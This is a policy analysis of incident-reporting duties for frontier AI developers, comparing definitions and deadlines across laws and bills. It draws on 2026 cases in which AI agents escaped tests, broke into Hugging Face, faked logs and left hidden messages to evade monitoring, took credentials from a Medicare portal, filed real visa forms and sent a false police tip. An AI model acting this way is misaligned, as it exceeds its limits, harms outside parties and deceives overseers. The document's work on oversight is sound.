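# Mandatory safety incident reporting by frontier AI developers through an independent intermediary

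## Reporting duties and the incidents of 2026

An incident reporting duty legally requires a company to tell an outside body when something it makes or runs has caused harm or come close to causing it. Airlines, offshore drillers, banks and hospitals have long had such duties. Since 2025, lawmakers have extended them to frontier developers, the companies that train AI models above a legal threshold, usually 10^26 computing operations. A reportable incident is an event that a developer must report because it meets a law's definition. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not.

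Most AI incident reporting rules require developers to report directly to a government office. Under an alternative design, developers report to an intermediary, which may check and publish the reports. The intermediary is separate from both the developer and the enforcing authority, the public body that can fine or sue a developer for breaching the reporting duty. Whether the intermediary is worth having depends on what the reports are for.

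### What the reports are for

The most urgent use of incident reports is emergency response. If an AI agent (an AI model that uses software tools to carry out a task by itself) has entered an organisation's systems, the organisation needs to know at once so that it can close the gap and look for damage. A short notice sent immediately is more useful to it than a full account a month later.

Learning across companies, by contrast, requires many detailed reports, including reports of near misses. Developers train similar models in similar ways, so a failure at one may well recur at another. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, argues that a growing body of reports can show which failures of control recur, which safeguards catch them, and which events look alarming in testing but rarely lead to harm. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in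 *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, similarly describe California's frontier AI law, SB 53, as producing evidence for later policy, which eases policymakers' choice between acting before they understand the risks and acting too late.

To hold a company accountable, courts, the public and the enforcing authority also want to establish what it knew, when, and whether it behaved properly afterwards.

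These aims conflict. A candid report, as Hoefer points out, may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Engineers elsewhere could use that information to prevent the next incident, but a plaintiff or prosecutor could also use it against the company. A company that expects this will disclose less. Early reports are also less complete, since the facts that matter for blame or for learning take weeks to establish. Publishing early can hurt the response too, if it draws attention to a weakness that nobody has fixed yet. Learning also benefits from many small reports, while emergency officials want a few serious ones.

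### The path of a report

Suppose that a developer's security staff, going through old logs, find that one of the developer's AI agents entered another organisation's computers during a test. The developer stops whatever is still running and warns that organisation, the affected party. The warning helps the affected party repair any damage. It also helps establish what happened, because the affected party holds its own server logs, which the developer cannot edit or select.

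Under a scheme with an intermediary, the developer also files a short initial report with that body, and supplementary reports as it learns more. The intermediary compares these reports with other evidence, passes what the law requires to the enforcing authority, and publishes a version for the public and rival developers. The enforcing authority then decides whether the developer breached its duty. If the scheme has no intermediary, a government office receives the report directly, and the same government may later use it against the developer.

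None of the incidents of 2026 followed this path from end to end.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, a large group of agents that OpenAI was putting through a cybersecurity test escaped the test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts open-source AI models and data. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found a shared message board and some 700 of them joined the attack.

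Hugging Face, the affected party, knew about the attack before OpenAI, the developer, and disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI made its public disclosure in late July, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The date when OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about its agents is unconfirmed, but Hugging Face must already have known about the attack by then.

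Even the date of detection is debatable. Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged noticing irregular activity as early as May, which is outside the period that the research groups METR and Redwood Research later agreed to investigate. The company had a warning about two months before the break-in if that activity counts as detection, but no warning if detection means tracing the attack to its own agents.

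California and the European Union then treated the attack differently. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, said that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. In Europe, OpenAI did report the attack to the AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees the most powerful models. The AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an article for the think tank CEPA. The article adds that it remains unclear whether European law required OpenAI to report the attack.

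### The Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, run by the agency Services Australia. On 18 June 2026, an internal OpenAI model working on a question about public spending on medicines gained access to non-public parts of a Medicare statistics website. Documents that an Australian minister tabled in parliament in November date the event to the early morning of 19 June because they use Australian time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses those documents to reconstruct what followed.

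OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. The team found it during a review of billions of past test and training runs, which the company began after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's email to Services Australia arrived at 2.42 am on 10 September, in an inbox the agency keeps for security tips from the public. Staff opened it the next afternoon during their daily check of the inbox. They confirmed on 15 September that the weakness was real, and Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security agency, the same day. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the case public from New York on 23 September, a date given in Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026).

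About twelve weeks passed between the access and the email. OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to notice the access and a little over four more to send the email. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) relays OpenAI's explanation that it wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete. OpenAI has since said that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Speed and completeness conflicted, and with no rule to settle which came first, the company chose completeness. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September and did not mention the incident.

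The government also lost time. The email went to an address meant for independent researchers, no official was responsible for receiving such notices, and Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. A duty to report would have helped less without a named recipient who checks reports at night. Documents in Information Age show that staff in Canberra were meanwhile worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to.

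OpenAI listed three other Australian bodies. It says it notified the Victorian health department on 10 September, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau on 18 September, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September, a day after Albanese went public. OpenAI said the activity at the institute fell below its disclosure thresholds because the access seemed consistent with public access. It has not explained what those thresholds are.

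OpenAI also changed what it reported. In its email, it wrote that it had found no evidence of the model accessing credentials. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the account OpenAI published on 29 September, the model had retrieved credentials from the Medicare service. An honest first report can easily be wrong on a point like this, and nobody outside the company could correct it.

Outsiders still dispute how serious the access was. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, examined archived copies of the portal and suggested that the agent may have used a route that the portal offered to guests. Neither OpenAI nor the government has released the agent's logs. Both say that no personal records leaked, but no independent party has confirmed this. The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that it had not begun an investigation because it had received no formal report of a crime,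 according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

### The visa applications and the police tip

Two cases at Anthropic involved no conventional break-in. In the first, a model under test was asked to fill in a practice copy of a United States government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. Between May and August 2026 it filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised. According to Hoefer's account of the episode, Anthropic itself reported it to the government and disclosed it publicly in October. The dates when Anthropic detected the applications and notified the government are unconfirmed.

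In the second case, an Anthropic model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September, told the police in early October and made it public that month. The police complained that Anthropic took roughly two months to detect and report it.

Nearly all of that delay came before detection. Once Anthropic knew, the notice followed within a couple of weeks at most. A strict deadline running from discovery would have brought the Medicare notice forward by about a month, but would have made little difference in Philadelphia, where the company had not seen what its model had done. Such deadlines reward a company for reporting quickly, but do not by themselves make it look for incidents.

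In October three US bodies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, published voluntary guidance on control incidents. It uses the term for events in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach the limits its operator set, whether or not an outsider is affected. This term fits both Anthropic cases better than "cyberattack", which usually implies that somebody's computers are the target. The visa applications look like a clear example of a control incident.

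### Who brought the cases to light

The incidents became public in different ways. The affected company disclosed the Hugging Face attack, a prime minister revealed the Medicare access, and Anthropic published its own two cases. Fischer and Presta write that Google's Gemini model broke into three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, doing so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Reuters tied OpenAI to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, traced the probing of Australian and American government sites to swarms of agents that it linked to OpenAI.

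In fairness to the companies, OpenAI published a technical report and let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic published at some length on its own failures. But the companies decided what to say and when. Both acknowledged to the Australian parliament in October that disclosure is currently at their own discretion, and said they would welcome a mandatory duty, according to ČT24, the Czech public broadcaster's news service, citing Reuters. The public cases don't show how many other incidents the developers have found and kept to themselves, or have not found.

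### The instruments in December 2026

The table gives each instrument's legal status and the body that receives the reports. "Not confirmed" means the recipient still needs to be checked against the statute or bill.

| Instrument | Legal status | Recipient of reports |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Law, in force | Governor's Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | Law, effective at the start of 2027 | Not confirmed |
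| Illinois SB 315 | Law, effective at the start of 2027 | Not confirmed |
| EU AI Act | Law, in force | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary code for meeting the Act's duties | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | House bill, under revision | Not confirmed |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Federal bill, not enacted | Not confirmed |
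| Super Intelligence Force's demand | Executive demand without a statute | Federal officials; process in preparation |
| Australia's plan of November 2026 | Government policy; bill due in 2027 | Australian government; exact office undecided |

Only California and the European Union had binding reporting duties in operation. California's law, SB 53, is the narrower successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition of an incident as California, and Fischer and Presta judge that none of the AI break-outs so far has clearly met it.

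Congress has passed nothing comparable. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act, which includes incident reporting duties, on 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By 1 December Representative Lori Trahan, an original cosponsor, was rewriting the bill to expand its reporting provisions and might proceed without Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes another House bill, dated 25 June, on reporting dangerous capabilities. It may be the AI Incident Reporting Act, though that is unconfirmed. Any bill not enacted before this Congress ends in January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.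 Democrats will then control both chambers with a Republican president in office, which leaves the scope and timing of any law uncertain, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

The White House has moved faster, but with a weaker legal basis. President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy on advanced AI. After the visa applications came to light, the force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a way for them to do so. According to MeriTalk, Jay Clayton, who heads the force, has said that it is considering mandatory reporting. The force has 120 days to send the president its recommendations, so they are due around the start of February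 2027. For now, compliance depends on the companies' wish to stay on good terms with the administration.

Australia's announcement of 10 November left the reporting duty unsettled, although several headlines suggested otherwise. The recommendation that the government accepted asks it to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" (Bot Mutiny, *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes*, 2026). Ministers went further that day, promising a new AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). They expect to introduce a bill early in 2027 but have given no date for the duties to begin (cash.ch, *Australien nimmt KI-Entwickler stärker in die Pflicht*).

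Every instrument in the table with a confirmed recipient has developers report directly to a government, without an intermediary. The recipients under the New York and Illinois laws and the two federal bills are unconfirmed, so those may or may not use one. The closest to a third-party role is in a draft federal bill that Anthropic has shared privately with members of Congress. The law firm Baker Botts explains in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that developers would report major incidents to the Department of Commerce, and that outside evaluators registered with the department would review each developer and have to report certain imminent risks themselves. The evaluators would give the government a second source of information, but the developer's own report would still go straight to the department.

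## Which events must be reported

A developer can legally keep a serious failure to itself if the definition of a reportable incident does not cover it. The definitions written since 2025 differ most on whether someone must be injured before the developer has to report.

### The definition in California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 requires developers to report any "critical safety incident". The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, puts four kinds of event under that term:

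- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its output), or altering or copying them out, if death or bodily injury results;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model, if it causes death or bodily injury;
- deception by a frontier model against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

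A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a crime such as murder, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property loss, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

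The category for materialised risks therefore seems to require a disaster on that scale. It strains the wording to include smaller harm from an event that might have grown that large. Only deception is reportable before anyone is harmed, and only if the developer judges that its model's behaviour has raised the risk of a catastrophe.

New York amended its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). The act now has the same four categories as California's law, as does Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology regulation. Both states had adopted California's definition before the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July.

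California's duty to report starts when the developer discovers an incident. Under the later New York and Illinois laws, the duty can start earlier, when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, even if the developer has not confirmed it. New York's Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, which probably excludes few widely available models.

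### Why the Hugging Face attack fell below California's threshold

California official Jonathan Snow said that the attack did not meet the threshold. Mission Local does not report his reasons in detail, but most of them follow from the statute.

Public accounts of the attack describe no death or injury, so it does not fall under the categories for weight theft and loss of control, which require one or the other. The agents did carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and escape their developer's control, conduct that SB 53 associates with catastrophic risk. But nothing suggests that the damage approached the law's $1 billion threshold. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

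The deception category is harder to rule out. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs looks much like deceiving a developer to subvert its monitoring. SB 53 excludes incidents during an evaluation only if they involve deception and the evaluation's purpose was to elicit it, although Mission Local describes the law as covering incidents outside an evaluation. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills, so the exclusion doesn't seem to apply. The office could still reasonably conclude that cheating on a test did not demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe, because the statute doesn't say how much higher the risk must be. METR published its findings in late August, after Snow had testified, so he may not have known about the logs.

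I would call the decision clearly right on three categories and arguable on deception.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local he believes SB 1047 would have covered the attack. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, then asked California to strengthen SB 53. In a post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company proposed that developers monitor models for serious incidents during training or evaluation. It defined these incidents as conduct that could bypass an outside organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

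That definition would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face without requiring an injury. But the passage Engadget quotes calls for monitoring without including a requirement that developers report what they find. The definition would also miss the visa applications and the false police tip, because neither involved a conventional break-in.

Changing SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident will probably take another bill. Governor Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that the state had designed the law to be updated as threats change. From 2027, it requires an annual review of the definitions that determine which models and developers it covers, but not of this one. New York and Illinois gave their offices broader scope, requiring annual reports, due from 2028 and 2029 respectively, to include any recommended changes to the law.

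### Definitions without an injury requirement

Under the EU Code of Practice, a theft of model weights can be reportable even if nobody is hurt. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, lists the incidents that the Code's signatories must report: serious disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches, including the copying out of weights; deaths; and serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The Code also covers more models than the American laws, because the EU's safety requirements start at 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

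The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as Obernolte introduced it in July, adopts the four state categories but drops the injury requirement from two of them, so any unauthorised access to weights and any loss of control would be reportable. The bill defines 22 terms, but not "loss of control". The number of reports would depend heavily on whether the phrase covers an agent that leaves its test environment for a few seconds or only a model that the developer can no longer stop.

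The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) goes further. House records list it as H.R. 9477, introduced on 25 June, so it is almost certainly the bill that PYMNTS described. It would let the Secretary of Commerce decide which models pose enough risk to be covered. Developers of those models would have to report behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to escape human oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access. They would also have to report any theft of model weights, and any attempted theft that had a credible prospect of success.

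The same bill adds three triggers based on what a model can do, even if it has not yet done it. They cover the ability to assist serious cyberattacks, the ability to help people obtain chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and evidence that a model can greatly speed up AI research without being prompted. Each ability must have potentially serious implications for national security or public safety.

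These capability triggers would give the government early warning, but they don't fit well in an incident law. Unlike a break-in, which happens on a particular day, a capability emerges gradually and may only become visible when someone tests for it, so it is hard to say when it has "occurred", as the bill puts it. A separate duty to report test results would probably work better for capabilities.

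Under the October 2026 guidance, a control incident occurs when a model significantly breaches its operator's limits without anyone instructing it to, even if no injury or dangerous capability is involved. NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology), one of the three agencies behind the guidance, had earlier proposed dividing AI incidents into attacks on AI systems and harm resulting from the use or failure of AI. The visa applications fit neither group well, because nobody attacked the model and the State Department processed none of the forms.

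The guidance also refers to control near misses. If a firewall stopped an agent that was trying to reach the open internet, that would presumably count as a near miss. The boundary is blurry, because an agent that attacks a firewall has arguably already breached its limits. Since the guidance is voluntary, neither term creates a duty to report.

### The choices inside a definition

Limiting the duty to events that cause actual harm keeps reports few and makes the duty easier to enforce, because a death or injury is hard to dispute. But the report may come too late to be useful. Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model for months before anybody is hurt, and the authorities would want to know on the day of the theft. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts both real-world harms and near misses as incidents, and notes that there was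 no consensus definition of an incident as of July 2025.

A definition can also depend on whether the model had been released. The Hugging Face attack and the visa applications both came from models under test, and the Medicare case involved an internal model. A reporting duty limited to released products would have missed all three. SB 53 has no such limit. It defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, and its reporting form must include whether the incident was associated with internal use.

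The European rules are less clear. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which Kodama and Chen quote, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. That may be one reason it is uncertain whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack in Europe.

The drafters must also decide whether reporting should depend on what the model was trying to do or on what it did. The deception category in the state laws and much of the AI Incident Reporting Act depend on the model's apparent aims. In the visa case, the model sent 20 applications to a real government department, but it seems to have been trying to finish its task, with no sign that it wanted to escape anyone's control. A test based on effects would cover that case more easily. Outsiders can also check effects against the affected party's own records, whereas evidence of a model's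 aims is mostly in the developer's logs. But blocked attempts have no outside effect, so only the model's behaviour shows what it was about to do.

With fixed thresholds, a developer knows in advance what it must report, but the thresholds can be useless early in an incident, when nobody knows whether the damage will reach $1 billion. Words like "serious", "significant" and "materially" allow a quicker decision, but the developer makes it first and has reasons to call an event minor. In the Australian cases, for example, OpenAI applied disclosure thresholds that it has never explained. The "reasonable belief" standard in New York and Illinois helps somewhat, because a court can ask what a sensible company would have concluded from the same facts.

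### Five events under five definitions

The table applies each definition to four incidents from 2026 and one hypothetical theft, as though every instrument had been in force at the time. Only California's result for the Hugging Face attack comes from an authority. The other results are readings of the definitions. "Doubtful" means the answer depends on an undefined term or a disputed fact.

| Event | California, New York and Illinois | EU Code of Practice | FRONTIER Act (bill) | AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Control incident (voluntary guidance) |
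|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | No, according to California; doubtful on deception | Doubtful, though OpenAI reported it | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| Medicare access | Probably not | Doubtful | Doubtful | Probably | Probably |
| Visa applications | No | Probably not | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes |
| False police tip | No | Probably not | Doubtful | Doubtful | Probably |
| Theft of weights by a person, with no injury | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

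The state laws do not clearly cover any of the five events. The theft is the most surprising gap, because stolen weights would let a criminal group or a hostile government run a frontier model without its developer's safeguards. The theft would not be clearly covered even if the weights were worth several billion dollars, because a catastrophic risk requires the model itself to do something dangerous, and in an ordinary theft a person does the stealing.

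The doubts about the Medicare case are mostly factual. If the agent used a route that the portal offered to guests, as The Record suggested, it may not have gained unauthorised access, though its retrieval of credentials suggests that it did. Under the FRONTIER Act the doubt is legal, because OpenAI could presumably have stopped the model at any time, and whether the company had "lost control" depends on a phrase that the bill does not define.

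The AI Incident Reporting Act exempts behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit, but only if the evaluation alone elicited it, the model is not in production use, and the behaviour does not indicate how the model would act once deployed. This exception probably would not have excused OpenAI from reporting the Hugging Face attack, because a hacking test is not designed to elicit an attack on a company outside the test.

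The false police tip could become reportable in Europe if it had worse consequences, such as a wrongful arrest, which might count as serious harm to fundamental rights. "Control incident" is the only term in the table whose definition covers the two Anthropic cases reasonably well, but it leaves out theft by a person, so a law based only on that term would need a separate rule for stolen weights.

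### The dispute over near misses

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the research organisation GovAI, recommends extending legal reporting requirements to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. GovAI concludes that the existing requirements have important gaps, since none of them brought the recent incidents to public notice.

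The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, published in May 2026, before the summer's attacks, argues that voluntary channels are generally better suited than mandatory reporting to near misses and other early warning signs. If the law made too many of these reportable, it says, companies might stop sharing them with each other, and officials might receive so many reports that they overlooked the serious ones. It adds that vague definitions would lead companies to report different things.

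Part of this disagreement is about what separates an incident from a near miss. Even the break-in at Hugging Face was only a near miss under SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion, but it was an incident under a rule that makes any break-in reportable. In most of GovAI's examples, agents likewise entered other companies' systems. These examples strongly support lowering the threshold, but they provide much less evidence on whether developers should report every failed attempt. GovAI does mention one apparent near miss, an attempt to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

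There is still a good argument for collecting reports of failed attempts. They are probably far more common than successful ones, and they can show which safeguard is about to fail. If three developers each find agents probing the same weakness in the same testing software, their combined reports can reveal a pattern that no single company would see, and they can fix the weakness before an agent gets through.

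The Forum's worry about the volume of reports also seems right to me. OpenAI found the Medicare access while reviewing billions of past runs. If even a tiny fraction of such runs contain a blocked attempt to break a rule, a duty to report each one separately would overwhelm the receiving office.

I find the argument about voluntary sharing less convincing. The Forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum says the first year brought concrete safety and security improvements, but its brief does not describe any of them. The members have so far shared information only with each other, so affected parties and governments do not benefit directly. Engadget reports that agents escaped from tests at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but outsiders do not know whether the members used the channel to warn each other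 about such escapes. Neither side measures how much a mandatory duty would reduce voluntary sharing, and the effect presumably depends on whether the authorities can use a report against the company that filed it.

The AI Incident Reporting Act proposes a compromise in which a near miss would be reportable if a serious incident was reasonably likely and was prevented only by something other than the developer's safeguards, such as an outsider's action or luck. This picks out the most worrying cases and limits the number of reports. But the receiving office would learn little about safeguards that only just worked, and a developer could avoid reporting by claiming that one of its controls had helped prevent the incident.

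### A two-tier trigger

A law could meet both sides' main concerns by requiring developers to report each incident individually and most near misses in periodic batches. No law or bill covered here works this way, but several contain parts of this approach.

In the first tier, a developer would have to report each of the following events separately, even if nobody was hurt:

- without instruction, a model enters a non-public part of someone else's computer system or uses credentials that it had no permission to use;
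- without instruction, a model sends an application, a payment or a false report to an outside organisation;
- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or a model copies its own weights out of the developer's control;
- a model falsifies records or otherwise deceives its developer to get around monitoring;
- a model contributes materially to a death, a serious injury or a serious disruption of essential services.

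The duty to report would apply during training, evaluation and internal use as well as after release. The exception for tests would cover only behaviour that a test is designed to elicit, and only while it stays inside the test environment. As the AI Incident Reporting Act suggests, a developer would also have to report a near miss individually if only luck or an outsider prevented one of the listed events.

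The second tier would cover attempts that the developer's own safeguards stopped. The developer would record these in a standard form and report them every three months, describing in full the attempts that got past at least one safeguard and only counting the rest. SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, so regular reporting would not be entirely new to them.

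All four real incidents and the hypothetical theft would fall into the first tier, though the Medicare access is in some doubt until someone establishes how the agent got in. GovAI would get mandatory reports of near misses, and the Forum would get a short list of urgent events instead of a large number of alerts. Companies could keep sharing information voluntarily without taking on new reporting duties, because the duty to report would depend on what the model did, not on whom the company had told.

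Under the draft, developers would be tempted to put embarrassing events in the quarterly batch, so someone would have to check samples of those records against the original logs. The rule on messages to outside organisations might also cover trivial mistakes, such as an agent submitting the same harmless form twice. The number of reports this would produce is unknown because developers do not publish how often their agents do such things. The law could let the enforcing authority use the first year's numbers to exempt minor types of event, and add new types as agents cause other kinds of problems.

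## When the report is due

A developer has a fixed time to report an incident, counted from a starting event. A law can also allow extensions, require supplementary reports as the developer learns more, and set a date for a final report on the cause. The time allowed is the easiest part to compare between laws, but the starting event would have mattered more in the incidents of 2026.

### The deadlines compared

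The table compares the AI deadlines with three from data protection and cybersecurity. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's privacy law, and NIS2 is its directive on the cybersecurity of essential services. CIRCIA is the US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022.

| Instrument | What starts the clock | First report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
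| California SB 53 | Discovery | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Amendments optional |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Facts supporting a reasonable belief | 72 hours | Not confirmed |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | Facts supporting a reasonable belief | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Facts supporting a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours from discovery for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Amendments as necessary |
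| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Knowledge or reasonable belief | 7 days; sooner for imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm | As material information becomes available |
| EU Code of Practice | Awareness that the developer's model was involved | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution |
| GDPR | Awareness of a personal data breach | 72 hours | In phases, without undue delay |
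| NIS2 | Awareness of a significant incident | 24-hour warning, then a fuller notice at 72 hours | Final report a month after the fuller notice |
| CIRCIA (rule not yet in force) | Reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours after a ransom payment | As new information emerges |

Under the clause that Kodama and Chen quote, SB 53's 24-hour deadline applies only when a developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious bodily injury. If somebody has already died and the danger has passed, the developer has 15 days. The opening summary in National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) applies the 24-hour deadline more broadly, to any incident involving death or serious bodily injury. The urgent notice goes to whichever authority suits the incident, such as the police.

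The Code of Practice gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Allowing more time for a death than for a theft makes sense if the reports are meant for emergency response, because officials can still limit the damage from a theft or a power cut, while it can take longer to establish that a model contributed to a death.

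CIRCIA's deadlines do not bind anyone yet. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) proposed the detailed rule in April 2024 and estimated that it would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). The agency missed a September 2026 target and sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the review was still pending on 10 November. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that the rule will take effect in early 2027, nearly five years after Congress passed the law.

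Reporting under the AI bills could be delayed in a similar way. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department 180 days to set up its reporting channel. The AI Incident Reporting Act would give the department 180 days to decide which models and developers the law covers, and nobody would have to report until the department had decided.

Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require reports to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents outside structured testing. Both limits would apparently exclude the Hugging Face attack, which began in a test of an unreleased model.

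### What starts the clock

The reporting period can start when the incident occurs, when someone suspects it, when the facts support a reasonable belief that it occurred, or when the developer confirms it. Any of the last three can count as discovery, the moment when the law treats the developer as knowing of the incident.

SB 53 does not define "discover." A developer could argue that it has not discovered an incident until its investigation, which could take months, has confirmed every element of the statutory definition, such as that a loss of control caused an injury.

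New York, Illinois and the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act leave less room for this argument. Under the House text, the reporting period starts when a developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief", even if no one at the company has formed that belief. Under the AI Incident Reporting Act, it starts when the developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that a reportable incident has happened. Read literally, that wording would not require a report from a company that had all the facts but never formed the belief.

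The false police tip shows how much the choice matters. Suppose that the Anthropic model sent it on 15 July, that staff found it on 25 September, and that on 1 October they confirmed it had reached the real police department. The exact days are illustrative, but they fit the months in Hoefer's account. Suppose also that monitoring software flagged the run on 3 August and nobody read the alert. Nothing suggests that this happened, but such an alert might be when suspicion begins. The table gives the deadlines under a law that covered the tip.

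| Starting event | Illustrative date | 72-hour deadline | 15-day deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | 15 July | 18 July | 30 July |
| Suspicion (the unread alert) | 3 August | 6 August | 18 August |
| Reasonable belief | 25 September | 28 September | 10 October |
| Confirmed discovery | 1 October | 4 October | 16 October |

Moving the start of the reporting period from confirmation to occurrence brings the deadline forward by 78 days, compared with 12 days for shortening the period from 15 days to 72 hours. Staff found the tip about eleven weeks after the model sent it. Anthropic told the police in early October, so on these dates it would have met a 15-day deadline counted from when staff found the tip.

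Occurrence is still a poor starting point for the deadline, since a developer cannot report an incident it does not know about. Suspicion is too early for a formal report, because security software raises too many false alarms to report each one formally. Reasonable belief is the best of the four starting points for a formal report, because a court can judge it from the company's own records and the company cannot postpone it by prolonging its investigation.

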